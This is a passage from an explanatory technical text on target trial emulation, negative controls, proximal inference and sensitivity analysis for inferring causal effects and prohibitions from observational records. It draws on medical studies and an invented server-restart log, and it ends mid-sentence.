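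No experiment could compare women who are already taking the pills with women who never have, because nobody can assign a woman to have taken them safely for the past three years. An analyst who had tried to describe the experiment would have noticed this. In target trial emulation, analysts first write a description of the randomised experiment they would have run, then imitate each part of it with recorded data.

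### The seven parts of the protocol

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, divide the target trial's protocol into seven parts. As an example, they ask whether combined hormone therapy raises the risk of breast cancer over five years.

The analyst first states who is eligible. The hormone therapy trial would admit women who are within five years of menopause, have never had cancer and have not used hormone therapy for two years. Eligibility may depend only on what was known at the start, so the analyst can't restrict the study to women who later took the pills for a year. The two-year gap makes this a new-user design, which includes only people who are starting the act being studied. Hernán and colleagues trace the name to a 2003 paper by Wayne Ray, though the idea is older. If the data lack the information a rule needs, the analyst has to settle for a different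 experiment. For example, insurance records may show that a woman had a mammogram but not what it found, so the analyst can't exclude women with a suspicious result.

The second part is the strategies. One group would avoid hormone therapy throughout, and the other would start the combined pills and continue unless they developed a blood clot, a heart attack or cancer. Women who started oestrogen-only pills followed neither strategy, so the analyst leaves them out. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary care, so everybody in the imitated experiment must know what they are taking.

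The trial would assign women at random, but in the records women and their doctors chose. The analyst tries to make up for this by comparing women who were alike in every recorded respect that affects both the choice and the risk of cancer. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* calls the lack of random assignment the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation.

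Follow-up starts at what epidemiologists call time zero, when a woman meets the eligibility rules and begins one of the strategies. A woman may be eligible for years before she starts the pills, if she ever does. The analyst can pick one eligible month as her time zero, or treat every month as the start of a new small trial and include her in each one for which she still qualifies.

The outcome is a diagnosis of breast cancer within five years. Doctors may look harder for cancer in women taking hormones, and so find more of it even if the hormones are harmless. Using deaths recorded in an independent registry as the outcome avoids this problem. An engineer who has just broken a rule may likewise watch the server more closely than usual, or be less willing to write down what happened.

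The causal contrast specifies which effect the analyst wants. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not people stick to it. Analysts working from records can usually estimate only a similar effect, that of starting the strategy. The per-protocol effect is the effect of following the strategy throughout. The choice matters for prohibitions. If half the people who start an act stop before it can hurt them, the intention-to-treat effect will be only about half the harm to those who carry on.

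The last part is the analysis plan, which fixes the calculations and the list of variables to adjust for. All seven parts together define a single quantity. For strategies a and b, the intention-to-treat version is

E[Y(a) | eligible at time zero] − E[Y(b) | eligible at time zero]

where Y(a) now means the outcome after starting strategy a.

The TARGET statement of 2025 is a standard for reporting such studies. Researchers use its 21-item checklist to describe each part of the target trial and how they imitated it with their data (*Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, 2026). The statement also encourages them to give the assumptions on which a causal reading depends. Such a standard was clearly needed. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 drug studies published in 2022 contained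 at least one bias that the researchers had introduced themselves.

### The hormone records analysed again

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, applied this approach to the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit for the heart. The nurses had reported on their health every two years, and the researchers treated each report as the start of a new trial, comparing women who had just started the combined pills with eligible women who had not.

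| Comparison | Relative risk of coronary heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Earlier studies pooled, users against non-users | 0.66 (0.53–0.84) |
| Nurses re-analysed, first two years after starting | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Nurses re-analysed, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Randomised trial | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |

The apparent protection disappeared. On a logarithmic scale, the figure for the whole follow-up is a little more than halfway from the pooled studies to the trial. The early increase in risk is in the same direction as the trial's, but its interval includes 1. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to two differences between the studies. The nurses were followed for a different length of time, and most women in the trial had gone through menopause long before they started the pills. The ratio was 0.84 among nurses within ten years of menopause and 1.12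 among the others. If that difference is real, a prohibition on hormone therapy for the sake of the heart should depend on how long ago a woman went through menopause.

The re-analysis used existing records. Much of what had looked like hidden differences between women who take pills and women who don't was therefore a mistake in the design, which an analyst can correct without new data.

### Immortal time

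Starting the clock too late causes prevalent-user bias, while starting it too early can create immortal time. This is a period of follow-up in which the members of a group cannot have had the bad outcome, because the analyst included only cases that got through the period without it. Fu and colleagues describe a study of metformin that followed patients from their first kidney test but counted them as users only if they later received the drug for more than 90 days. Anyone who died before then counted as a non-user, so the study wrongly attributed to metformin the survival that patients needed to count as users.

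An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 200 servers develop the same fault and a fifth of them crash within an hour. Engineers plan to force a restart on 100 of the servers, but they need that first hour to save data. In the second hour, a fifth of the servers still running crash, whether or not they are restarted.

Of the 100 servers due for a restart, 20 crash before anyone gets to them. The engineers restart the other 80, and 16 of these crash. Of the 100 servers they meant to leave alone, 36 crash over the two hours. An analyst who sorts the log by what happened gets this:

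| | Servers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Not restarted | 120 | 56 | 47% |

Restarting appears to prevent more than half of the crashes, even though it has no effect. Suppose instead that restarting doubles the risk of a crash in the second hour, from 20% to 40%. Then 32 of the 80 restarted servers crash, and restarting still looks safer than leaving servers alone. An agent that learned from this table would fail to infer the prohibition on restarting that it needed.

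The simplest repair is to start follow-up after the first hour and count only servers still running. That leaves 80 servers in each group, with crash rates of 40% and 20%. But an analyst who wants to know the risk from the moment the fault appears cannot tell at that moment which servers the engineers would restart. Hernán and Robins solve this by copying every record and putting one copy under each strategy, "restart after an hour" and "never restart". The 40 crashes in the first hour then count under both. After an hour, the analyst drops each copy that no longer fits its strategy, which leaves 80 running servers under each. Each of these counts twice, because the 80 must represent all 160 servers still running. The totals are 40 + 2 × 32 = 104 crashes in 200 (52%) for restarting and 40 + 2 × 16 = 72 in 200 (36%) for not restarting. These rates are correct if the engineers did not pick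 their 80 servers for reasons missing from the log.

Errors of this size occur in published research. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, collect several cases in which researchers analysed a question both ways:

| Question | Flawed design | Emulation | Randomised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer prolong life? | 0.56 | 1.12 | Compatible with the emulation |
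| Does a shorter course of chemotherapy for colon cancer cost lives? | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Do statins prevent cancer? | 0.23 | 1.02 | No effect |

The figures are hazard ratios, except for 0.23, which is an odds ratio for lung cancer among people who had taken statins for more than four years. That analysis also included existing users. In the colon cancer studies, researchers grouped patients by how long their treatment turned out to last. Patients who died early could not have completed a long course, so short courses appeared to increase deaths. An algorithm that inferred prohibitions from those results would have forbidden doctors to stop treatment early, although the trial found no sign that stopping early was worse. Immortal time can therefore produce false prohibitions as well as hide real ones.

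### How well emulations match real trials

Researchers can test the method by emulating trials that somebody has actually run. The largest coordinated attempt, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, later collected 106 pairs of an emulation and its trial from 49 publications, including most of those in RCT-DUPLICATE. The table shows the correlation between the effects found by the emulations and by the trials, where 1 would be perfect:

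| Collection | All pairs | Close emulations only |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE | 0.82 (32 pairs) | 0.93 (16 pairs) |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.58 (106 pairs) | 0.83 (62 pairs) |

An emulation was close if it could match the trial's comparator and outcome reasonably well and the trial had no features absent from ordinary care, such as admitting only patients who had already responded to the drug. The correlation of 0.58 would be considerably higher without one outlier. On average, the emulations were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The results of each trial and its emulation differed by no more than chance could explain in 79% of the pairs, but agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect in only half.

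Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for features that predicted disagreement in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Three features accounted for nearly all the variation beyond chance:

- treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it;
- the trial made participants stop a drug that ordinary patients would have continued;
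- the drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients gave up on it sooner than trial participants.

Wang and colleagues also found worse agreement for slow-acting treatments, and some sign of worse agreement when the emulation measured the outcome poorly or studied different people. Two emulations used data on American veterans, 98.8% of them men, to imitate a trial in which 66% of participants were men, and both failed to reproduce the trial's result. But in the larger collection, a model that combined the best predictors explained only about 10% of the variation, so the result from 29 pairs may not hold generally. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* (2026) found that only 9 of 21 emulations agreed with their trials on both the size of the effect and its significance. The 9 that agreed had imitated a median of 80% of the trial's eligibility rules, compared with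 52% for the others.

This record is encouraging for acts that people take often, but it is less informative about prohibitions. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that insurance data seemed able to reproduce, which requires plenty of patients on each treatment. All the emulations that Wang and colleagues collected were also done after the trial results had been reported, so the researchers could have known what answer to expect. Two of the features that Heyard and colleagues identified have counterparts in a log of engineering work. An engineer may begin a repair in a tool that the log does not cover, and the harm from deleting a backup appears only when someone needs it months later.

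### A learned rule for vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an emulation for a learned policy. In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin, but no trial has established when to add it.

The study's design has many of the parts of a target trial emulation, though the researchers did not present it as one. Patients were eligible in their first episode of septic shock if they were already receiving norepinephrine. This requirement restricts the comparison to people for whom a second drug was a realistic option. Follow-up began at the onset of shock and lasted up to 120 hours, and the choice each hour was whether to start vasopressin. The researchers trained the learner on 3,608 patients from five Californian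 hospitals and tested its rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients in the test group, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

To deal with confounding, the researchers weighted each hour according to how likely the treatment was for a patient in that recorded condition, including blood pressure, organ failure and blood lactate. After weighting, the odds of dying in hospital when doctors acted as the rule recommended were 0.81 times the odds when they did not (interval 0.73 to 0.91). The researchers judged each hour by what doctors did in that hour, so patients did not have to survive for days for their treatment to count as following the rule.

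There are several reasons to doubt that the rule would save that many lives. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and both could affect the treatment and the outcome. The researchers' calculation implies that an unrecorded factor of moderate strength could explain the whole association. The result was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. Patients whose treatment followed the rule also had less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine, whereas earlier randomised trials had found little improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*.

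A written protocol would have exposed two further problems. One of the checks for confounding kept only patients who later received vasopressin, so eligibility depended on future treatment. The causal contrast is also unclear. A hospital would want to know whether the rule beats usual care, but the figure of 0.81 compares hours when doctors agreed with the rule to hours when they did not, and usual care contains both. Of the 2,362 patients who were given vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, only 338 received it in the hour the rule recommended. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that a randomised trial should come before any use at the bedside.

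### A protocol for the forced restart

No published study appears to have used target trial emulation to infer constraints for software, so the following is a proposal. The target trial would test whether forcing a restart on a loaded server causes more outages than a rolling restart.

| Part | The experiment one would run | Its imitation in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Servers with a memory leak that still carry traffic, where engineers could do either kind of restart and have done neither in the past week | The same rules, applied only to entries from before the engineer acted |
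| Strategies | Force a restart now, or begin a rolling restart now | The first kind of restart the engineer began |
| Assignment | A coin toss | The engineer's choice, adjusted for the amount of traffic, the time of day, the state of the server and the engineer's experience |
| Start of follow-up | The coin toss | The engineer's first restart command |
| Outcome | An outage within two hours | The same, taken from automatic monitoring and not from the engineer's notes |
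| Causal contrast | The effect of beginning one kind of restart instead of the other | The same, so a rolling restart that stalls and ends as a forced one still counts as rolling |
| Analysis | The difference in the share of restarts followed by an outage | The same difference between comparable sessions, with the adjustments fixed before anyone looks at the outages |

Filling in the eligibility row can change what the log seems able to answer. Take the earlier version of the log, in which engineers forced 102 restarts and did 300 rolling ones for the same fault, and suppose that it now has every field the protocol needs. The analyst applies the rules one at a time:

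| Sessions that remain | Forced | Rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 102 | 300 |
| Server still carries traffic | 2 | 300 |
| Software would accept a forced restart | 2 | 180 |
| Spare machines available for a rolling restart | 0 | 180 |

The second rule removes the 100 drained servers, where a rolling restart was of no use because there was no work to wait for. The third removes 120 payment servers, because the management software refuses forced restarts on them. The last removes both forced restarts on loaded servers, because the engineers had no spare machines and so could not have done a rolling restart.

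Both kinds of restart appeared in the full log, but no engineer who could have done either kind on a loaded server forced a restart. The log therefore contains no evidence on which is more dangerous in that situation, and positivity fails. Comparing the 2 forced restarts with the 300 rolling ones would have hidden this. The 2 forced restarts belong to a different experiment, in which the alternative is to leave the server running and call for more machines.

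Medical trials usually exclude anyone with a known reason not to receive the treatment. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) uses as its example an aspirin trial that admits only people with no contraindications to aspirin. Copying that rule would exclude exactly the cases that a prohibition covers, so the protocol should instead drop only sessions where the act was impossible and keep those where people obeyed a rule. The analyst can then count how often somebody broke the rule. That count was large enough to be useful for metformin and poor kidney function, but it is zero for forced restarts on loaded servers with spare machines.

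### What a protocol cannot repair

If the log does not record traffic, the analyst can follow every other part of the protocol and still get the wrong answer. Every restart has a clear time zero and no server is selected for having survived something, but the bias from draining remains, so forced restarts still look slightly safer than rolling ones.

Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, prefers "approximation" to "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment, and "emulation" may suggest a closer likeness to a trial than is possible. The tables can mislead in the same way. Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, warn that the method cannot remove unmeasured confounding. Yet in their worked example on blood-pressure drugs and tooth decay, the assignment row of the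 table describes patients with the same recorded traits as randomly assigned, although doctors chose the drugs. The entry presents the assumption that there is no hidden context as a step the researchers carried out. For the restart log, that row should instead list an engineer's possible reasons for choosing one restart over the other and mark those the log does not record.

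## Detecting hidden context and measuring how much would change the verdict

An analyst can sometimes tell that unrecorded reasons are distorting a comparison, without knowing what those reasons were, by looking in the log for an effect that the act could not have had. For example, if forced restarts appear to change something that happened before the restart, the restarted servers must already have differed from the others.

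Epidemiologists call this test a negative control. A negative control outcome is an outcome that the act under study cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is an act that cannot affect the outcome under study. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires that the control have no causal link to its counterpart and that it be subject to the same hidden context as the real comparison. If both conditions hold, an association between the control and its counterpart is a sign of bias.

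The second condition is easy to overlook. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, point out that the last digit of a person's zip code would be a poor control in a study of diet. The digit neither causes disease nor depends on anything about a person's health, so it would show no association however biased the study was. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of them explained why the control should share the bias of the real comparison.

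### Flu vaccination before the flu season

A flu vaccine can prevent few deaths while hardly any flu is circulating, so deaths before the season can serve as a negative control outcome. Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, used this to test the very large benefits that earlier studies had reported. They studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, with 95% intervals in brackets:

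| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before flu season, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent. Healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated, and this difference was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved all the relative risk estimates further from 1, so it did not remove the bias. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada.

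These figures are much better for detecting the bias than for correcting it. Dividing the ratio during the season by the ratio before it gives 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. More likely, the bias faded over the winter. If it faded steadily on a logarithmic scale, a useless vaccine would have produced a mid-season ratio of about 0.54, close to the 0.56 that Jackson and colleagues found. This calculation is so rough that it could easily miss a modest real benefit.

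Some researchers disputed that the off-season results showed bias. According to the review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, Hak and colleagues suggested that flu circulating just before and after the season might explain them. Such circulation would break the first condition, but it can hardly explain why the apparent benefit was larger before the season than during it. Nichol and colleagues objected that many frail people do get vaccinated. Wong and colleagues then reanalysed one of the disputed databases using an instrument (something that affected health only through vaccination), and the off-season benefit disappeared.

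Better records of frailty can also help. MDedge reported on a 2008 Seattle study in which vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before flu season began. This difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for frailty and illness. A negative control like this can therefore help researchers judge whether they have adjusted for enough.

### Calibrating with many controls

A single control can be hard to interpret. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, describe a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis with three negative controls: a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal. Two of the three had a statistically significant association with multiple sclerosis. This might mean that the whole study was biased, that only its smaller effects were doubtful, or that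 the two associations were due to chance.

Empirical calibration uses many controls to estimate how large the bias tends to be. In a 2014 paper, Schuemie and colleagues imitated published studies of two drugs, isoniazid for tuberculosis and the antidepressant sertraline, then repeated each analysis with drugs that, as far as anyone knew, did not cause the harm in question. A sound method should find a significant association for about 5% of such drugs.

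| Harm and study design | Control drugs with enough data | Significant before calibration | Significant after calibration | Typical ratio for a control drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury, cohort | 34 | 17 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Stomach bleeding, case-control | 46 | 33 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stomach bleeding, self-controlled | 46 | 33 | 3 | 2.2 |

The calibration works on the logarithms of the ratios. It treats the bias in each study as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which it estimates from the controls. For a new estimate y with standard error s, the test statistic is then

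z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

An ordinary significance test sets μ and σ to zero. A longer log makes s smaller but leaves σ unchanged. In the case-control study, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 for bleeding, and an ordinary test gave a result that extreme less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. But the typical harmless drug had a ratio of 2.5 in the same study, and calibration raised the probability for sertraline to 71%. Isoniazid had a ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, and its probability was still only 1% after calibration.

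Controls can also show whether a design has worked. In the 2018 paper, Schuemie and colleagues imitated two comparisons of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin, with 49 control outcomes, such as ingrown nails, for which the correct ratio was 1. Both designs compared new users of one drug with new users of the other, but only one adjusted for recorded differences between patients. Its 95% intervals contained 1 for 88% of the controls, compared with 47% for the unadjusted design, so an active comparator alone did not remove the bias. Calibration raised these figures to 94% and 98%, respectively. *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, which compared two bone drugs, found little bias to correct, since 91% to 96% of its control intervals contained 1 before calibration.

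Calibrating intervals also requires positive controls, where the act has a known effect. Schuemie and colleagues made artificial ones by adding cases of ingrown nails and similar outcomes to the records. They avoided real harms partly because doctors who know that a drug causes a harm prescribe it differently.

The same change in behaviour makes calibration doubtful for prohibitions. The method assumes that the bias in the comparison of interest comes from the same distribution as the bias in the controls. But people avoid a forbidden act specifically where they expect it to do damage, whereas they choose harmless acts for many reasons. In the original restart log, the outage rate after forced restarts was 1.96 times the rate in other sessions, while the true ratio was about 48. Calibrating with harmless acts whose biases averaged zero and varied as much as in the liver study (σ = 0.54) would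 raise the upper end of the 95% interval only from about 8 to about 11, still far below the true ratio.

Calibration also makes real harms harder to detect, because it makes every result less certain. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrated results are no more reliable than uncalibrated ones if the controls do not represent the bias in question.

### A control for the forced restart

No published study appears to have used negative controls to infer constraints for software, so this is a proposal with invented numbers. Many servers raise an alert when users' requests become slow. An alert that came before a restart satisfies the first condition, because the restart cannot have caused it. It satisfies the second because traffic both slows requests and determines how much damage a restart does.

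Suppose alerts occur in the ten minutes before the restart on 25% of loaded servers and 1% of drained ones. For sessions without a forced restart, the analyst would check the ten minutes before a comparable moment, such as the same number of minutes after the session began. The log would contain alerts in that window for about 2,020 of these 9,898 sessions, or 20%. If engineers had forced restarts on a typical mix of servers, about 21 of the 102 restarts would have followed an alert, instead of the one or two expected in this log.

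The analyst can conclude that engineers forced restarts on quieter servers, and that the recorded outage rate of 2% probably understates the rate for servers in general. The alerts alone do not show by how much.

This control fails if engineers react to the alerts. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 drained servers, an alert led an engineer to drain the server and then force a restart. Alerts would then precede about 21% of forced restarts, almost the same share as in the other sessions. The control would suggest no bias, even though most forced restarts were still on drained servers. If engineers instead responded to alerts by forcing restarts at once, alerts would be more common before restarts even if traffic had no other influence on the choice. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, warns both that opposing biases can cancel and that an association can come from something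 other than the hidden context being tested for. Response times that the server records automatically, and that no engineer sees during the session, would be a safer control.

A negative control exposure would work badly here because draining affects outages only in combination with a forced restart. Suppose engineers usually update a server's inventory label while the server is drained. Label updates could serve as the control, since they cannot cause an outage and the same hidden context influences when they happen. But if outages in sessions without a forced restart are equally common on drained and loaded servers, label updates will show no association with outages in those sessions, and the control will miss the hidden context.

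### Correcting the bias with a pair of controls

Under stronger assumptions, two controls together can remove the bias. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, start from the observation that recorded variables are at best proxies for what drove a decision. Proximal causal inference does this with one proxy linked to the choice of act and another linked to the outcome. In medicine, according to *The Proximal ID Algorithm* (2021), these could be tests from before and after treatment that each give incomplete information about how a disease is progressing.

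For the restarts, the alerts can be the second proxy. The first could be a maintenance notice, if engineers post one for 90% of drained servers and 10% of loaded ones. Imagine a log a hundred times as long as the original, with the same proportions. It contains 10,200 forced restarts:

| Forced restarts | Number | After an alert | Followed by an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a notice | 9,020 | 1.05% | 1.13% |
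| Without a notice | 1,180 | 4.66% | 10.0% |

Servers without a notice were more often loaded, so both rates are higher for them. Each extra percentage point of alerts goes with (10.0 − 1.13)/(4.66 − 1.05), or about 2.46, extra points of outages. Across all sessions, the alert rate is 20.2%. Forcing a restart every time would therefore cause outages in

10.0% + 2.46 × (20.2% − 4.66%) = 48.2%

of sessions. That is the correct answer, and the calculation never used a record of draining. In general, with Z for the notice and W for the alert, the analyst looks for a function b that satisfies

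E[Y | A = a, Z = z] = E[b(W, a) | A = a, Z = z] for every z

and then estimates E[Y(a)] as the average of b(W, a) over all sessions. Bots and colleagues call b the confounding bridge.

The method works only if the notice affects neither the alerts nor the outages, except through its link with draining, and the restart does not affect the alerts. The proxies must also vary enough with the hidden context to distinguish all its relevant levels, a condition called completeness. A yes-or-no notice and a yes-or-no alert can handle two levels of traffic but not, in general, three. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) adds that the analyst must correctly sort the recorded variables into common causes of act and outcome, proxies for the act, and proxies for the outcome.

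Even with good proxies, the correction needs records of people breaking the rule. The longer log contains 200 forced restarts on loaded servers and about 120 outages from them. The original log contains only two such restarts, too few to estimate the slope of 2.46. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) applies proximal inference to sequences of decisions, where the proxies have to account for the hidden context at every step.

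### How strong would the hidden context have to be?

When no good control exists, an analyst can ask how strong the hidden context would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, measure the strength with two ratios. RR₁ is how many times as common a hidden circumstance is in one group as in the other, and RR₂ is how many times higher it can make the risk. If the circumstance has several levels, one takes the largest ratio of each kind. Together they give the bounding factor

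B = RR₁ RR₂ / (RR₁ + RR₂ − 1)

The hidden context can make the observed risk ratio at most B times too large or too small. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives the result in both directions:

RR_observed / B₁ ≤ RR_true ≤ RR_observed × B₀

B₁ uses a circumstance more common among cases where people performed the act, and B₀ uses one more common where they did not. B is always smaller than either ratio. A circumstance that is twice as common in one group and doubles the risk gives a B of only 1.33, so it could reduce an observed ratio of 2.1 to no lower than 1.58.

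The E-value is the strength both ratios would need in order to explain away an apparent harm completely:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Fu and colleagues describe a study in which patients taking a drug for high potassium had 1.25 times the risk of serious bowel problems. The E-value is about 1.8, so a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the whole result. For metformin in patients with an eGFR below 30, the E-value is about 3.6 for the Pennsylvania hazard ratio of 2.07 and about 2.0 for the lower end of its interval, 1.33.

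The E-value is calculated for the worst case of how common the hidden factor is, in which everyone who took the drug has it. For an observed ratio of 1.57, the E-value is 2.5. But *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies* (1999) calculates that a factor present in 20% of people would have to multiply the odds of both treatment and outcome by 4 to 5 to explain the same ratio.

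Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that their title, "Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions", needs some explanation. Calculating how strong the hidden context must be to change the verdict requires no assumptions about that context, but claiming that it is weaker than that does.

#### Harm that the log hides

For prohibitions, it is often more important to know how much harm an apparently safe act could be hiding. In the restart log, 80.8% of the sessions without a forced restart were on loaded servers, compared with 2.0% of those with one, so RR₁ is about 41. A forced restart causes an outage 60% of the time on a loaded server and 1% on a drained one, so RR₂ is 60. This gives

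B = 41 × 60 / (41 + 60 − 1) ≈ 25

Multiplying the observed ratio of 1.96 by the unrounded B gives about 48, which matches the true ratio. The match is partly luck, because 2 recorded outages is slightly fewer than expected. Still, hidden context of this strength can make a 48-fold increase in risk look like a twofold one.

Few factors in medicine are so strong. Ding and VanderWeele's table of bounding factors stops where both ratios are 10 and B is 5.26. But a strictly obeyed rule is enough to make RR₁ very large, because people then almost never perform the act in the dangerous cases. If nobody had forced a restart on a loaded server, RR₁ would be infinite and B would equal RR₂. The hidden harm would then be limited only by how much more dangerous the act is in those cases, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

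A high E-value can also be misleading in an engineering log. In the log where engineers forced restarts only on servers about to fail, restarting nearly halved those servers' risk of an outage, but the outage rate was still 99 times as high after a restart as in other sessions. The E-value is about 198, which would reassure most readers of a medical study. It is misleading here because the warning signs were that strongly associated with both restarts and outages.

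The bounding factor, B, gives a more useful result for metformin. Among patients with an eGFR of 30 to 44, the Pennsylvania hazard ratio was 1.09. Hiding a doubling of the risk would require a B of 2/1.09, or 1.83. A trait that was three times as common among patients not on metformin and tripled their risk would produce a B about that large. Adjusting for the recorded traits had changed the ratio by a factor of only 1.15, so unrecorded traits would have to matter considerably more than all the recorded ones together. That is possible but not the most likely explanation for the low ratio.

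### Bounds for policies and sequences of decisions

Researchers who evaluate learned policies usually limit the hidden context in a different way. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the marginal sensitivity model, which restricts how much the hidden context U can change the odds of taking an act:

1/Γ ≤ odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x) ≤ Γ

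The odds are π/(1 − π), where π is the probability of taking the act. A Γ of 1 means that there is no hidden context, and a Γ of 2 means that knowing it could at most double or halve the odds. The analyst then reweights the recorded cases in every way that Γ allows and reports the lowest and highest estimates. For a policy of always forcing a restart, the original log gives:

| Γ | Lowest possible outage rate | Highest possible outage rate |
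|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 41 | 0.07% | 80% |

The true rate is 48.2%. Engineers forced restarts in 1.02% of all sessions but in only 0.025% of those on loaded servers, so the odds differ by a factor of about 41. Only the last row's range contains the true rate, and that range is not much narrower than the bounds computed without assumptions.

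The difficulty is choosing Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bases the choice on policymakers' beliefs about the hidden context, but suggests checking it against another source where one exists. In a study of job training, the random assignment of eligibility provided the check. Another common approach is to measure how much the recorded variables change the odds and assume that the hidden ones change them no more than that. This is risky when looking for prohibitions. If the fault and the time of day each doubled the odds of a forced restart, an analyst might settle on a Γ of 2 and conclude that the outage rate could not exceed 4%, even though the most important influence on the engineers' choice was missing from the log.

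Hidden context causes larger errors when it affects many decisions in a row. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that the possible error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If hidden context can distort the weight on a case by a factor of 1.5 at each of 13 steps, the total distortion could reach a factor of 1.5¹³, or nearly 200.

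They therefore study situations in which hidden context affects only one decision. In their sepsis example, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first antibiotics, but afterwards the staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, their comparison of policies still gave a clear answer with Γ above 5 when hidden context affected one decision, but became uninformative near 1.5 when it affected all of them. They define Γ by comparing two hidden contexts with each other instead of with the average. By that measure, Γ for the restart log would have to be about 210.

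Kallus and Zhou allow hidden context at every step of an endless task, but they assume that earlier acts do not influence it. This covers a fixed trait, such as a patient's social circumstances, or a disturbance that arises afresh at each step. They note that without some such restriction, the bounds might have to be infinitely conservative. The assumption would fail if an engineer had drained the server earlier in the same session, because the engineer's own act would then have created the hidden context. Under the assumption, their bounds are sharp, meaning that the data do not justify any narrower range. Computing the bounds exactly is practical only for small problems, so Kallus and Zhou also give an approximate method and test it on a simulated grid.

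*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) extended this work from evaluating a policy to learning one. The method estimates the value of each act under the worst hidden context that the sensitivity model allows, then chooses the act with the highest worst-case value. It can handle many continuous measurements, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied it to real sepsis records. They prefer it to proximal inference because nobody can verify completeness, and small errors in the data can greatly change a proximal estimate. But nobody can verify the sensitivity model's limit on hidden context from the log either.

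The worst case is also limited by the recorded outcomes. If none of the forced restarts had caused an outage, including the two on a loaded server, every reweighting would give an outage rate of zero. And if nobody had ever forced a restart on a loaded server, no finite Γ would be large enough.

### When forbidding is the cheaper error

A range of possible harm still has to lead to a decision. Let q be the probability that an act does harm that would not otherwise have happened. Let c_over be the cost of forbidding the act when it would have been harmless, and c_under the cost of permitting it when it does harm. Permitting the act has an expected cost of q × c_under, and forbidding it has one of (1 − q) × c_over. Forbidding is cheaper if

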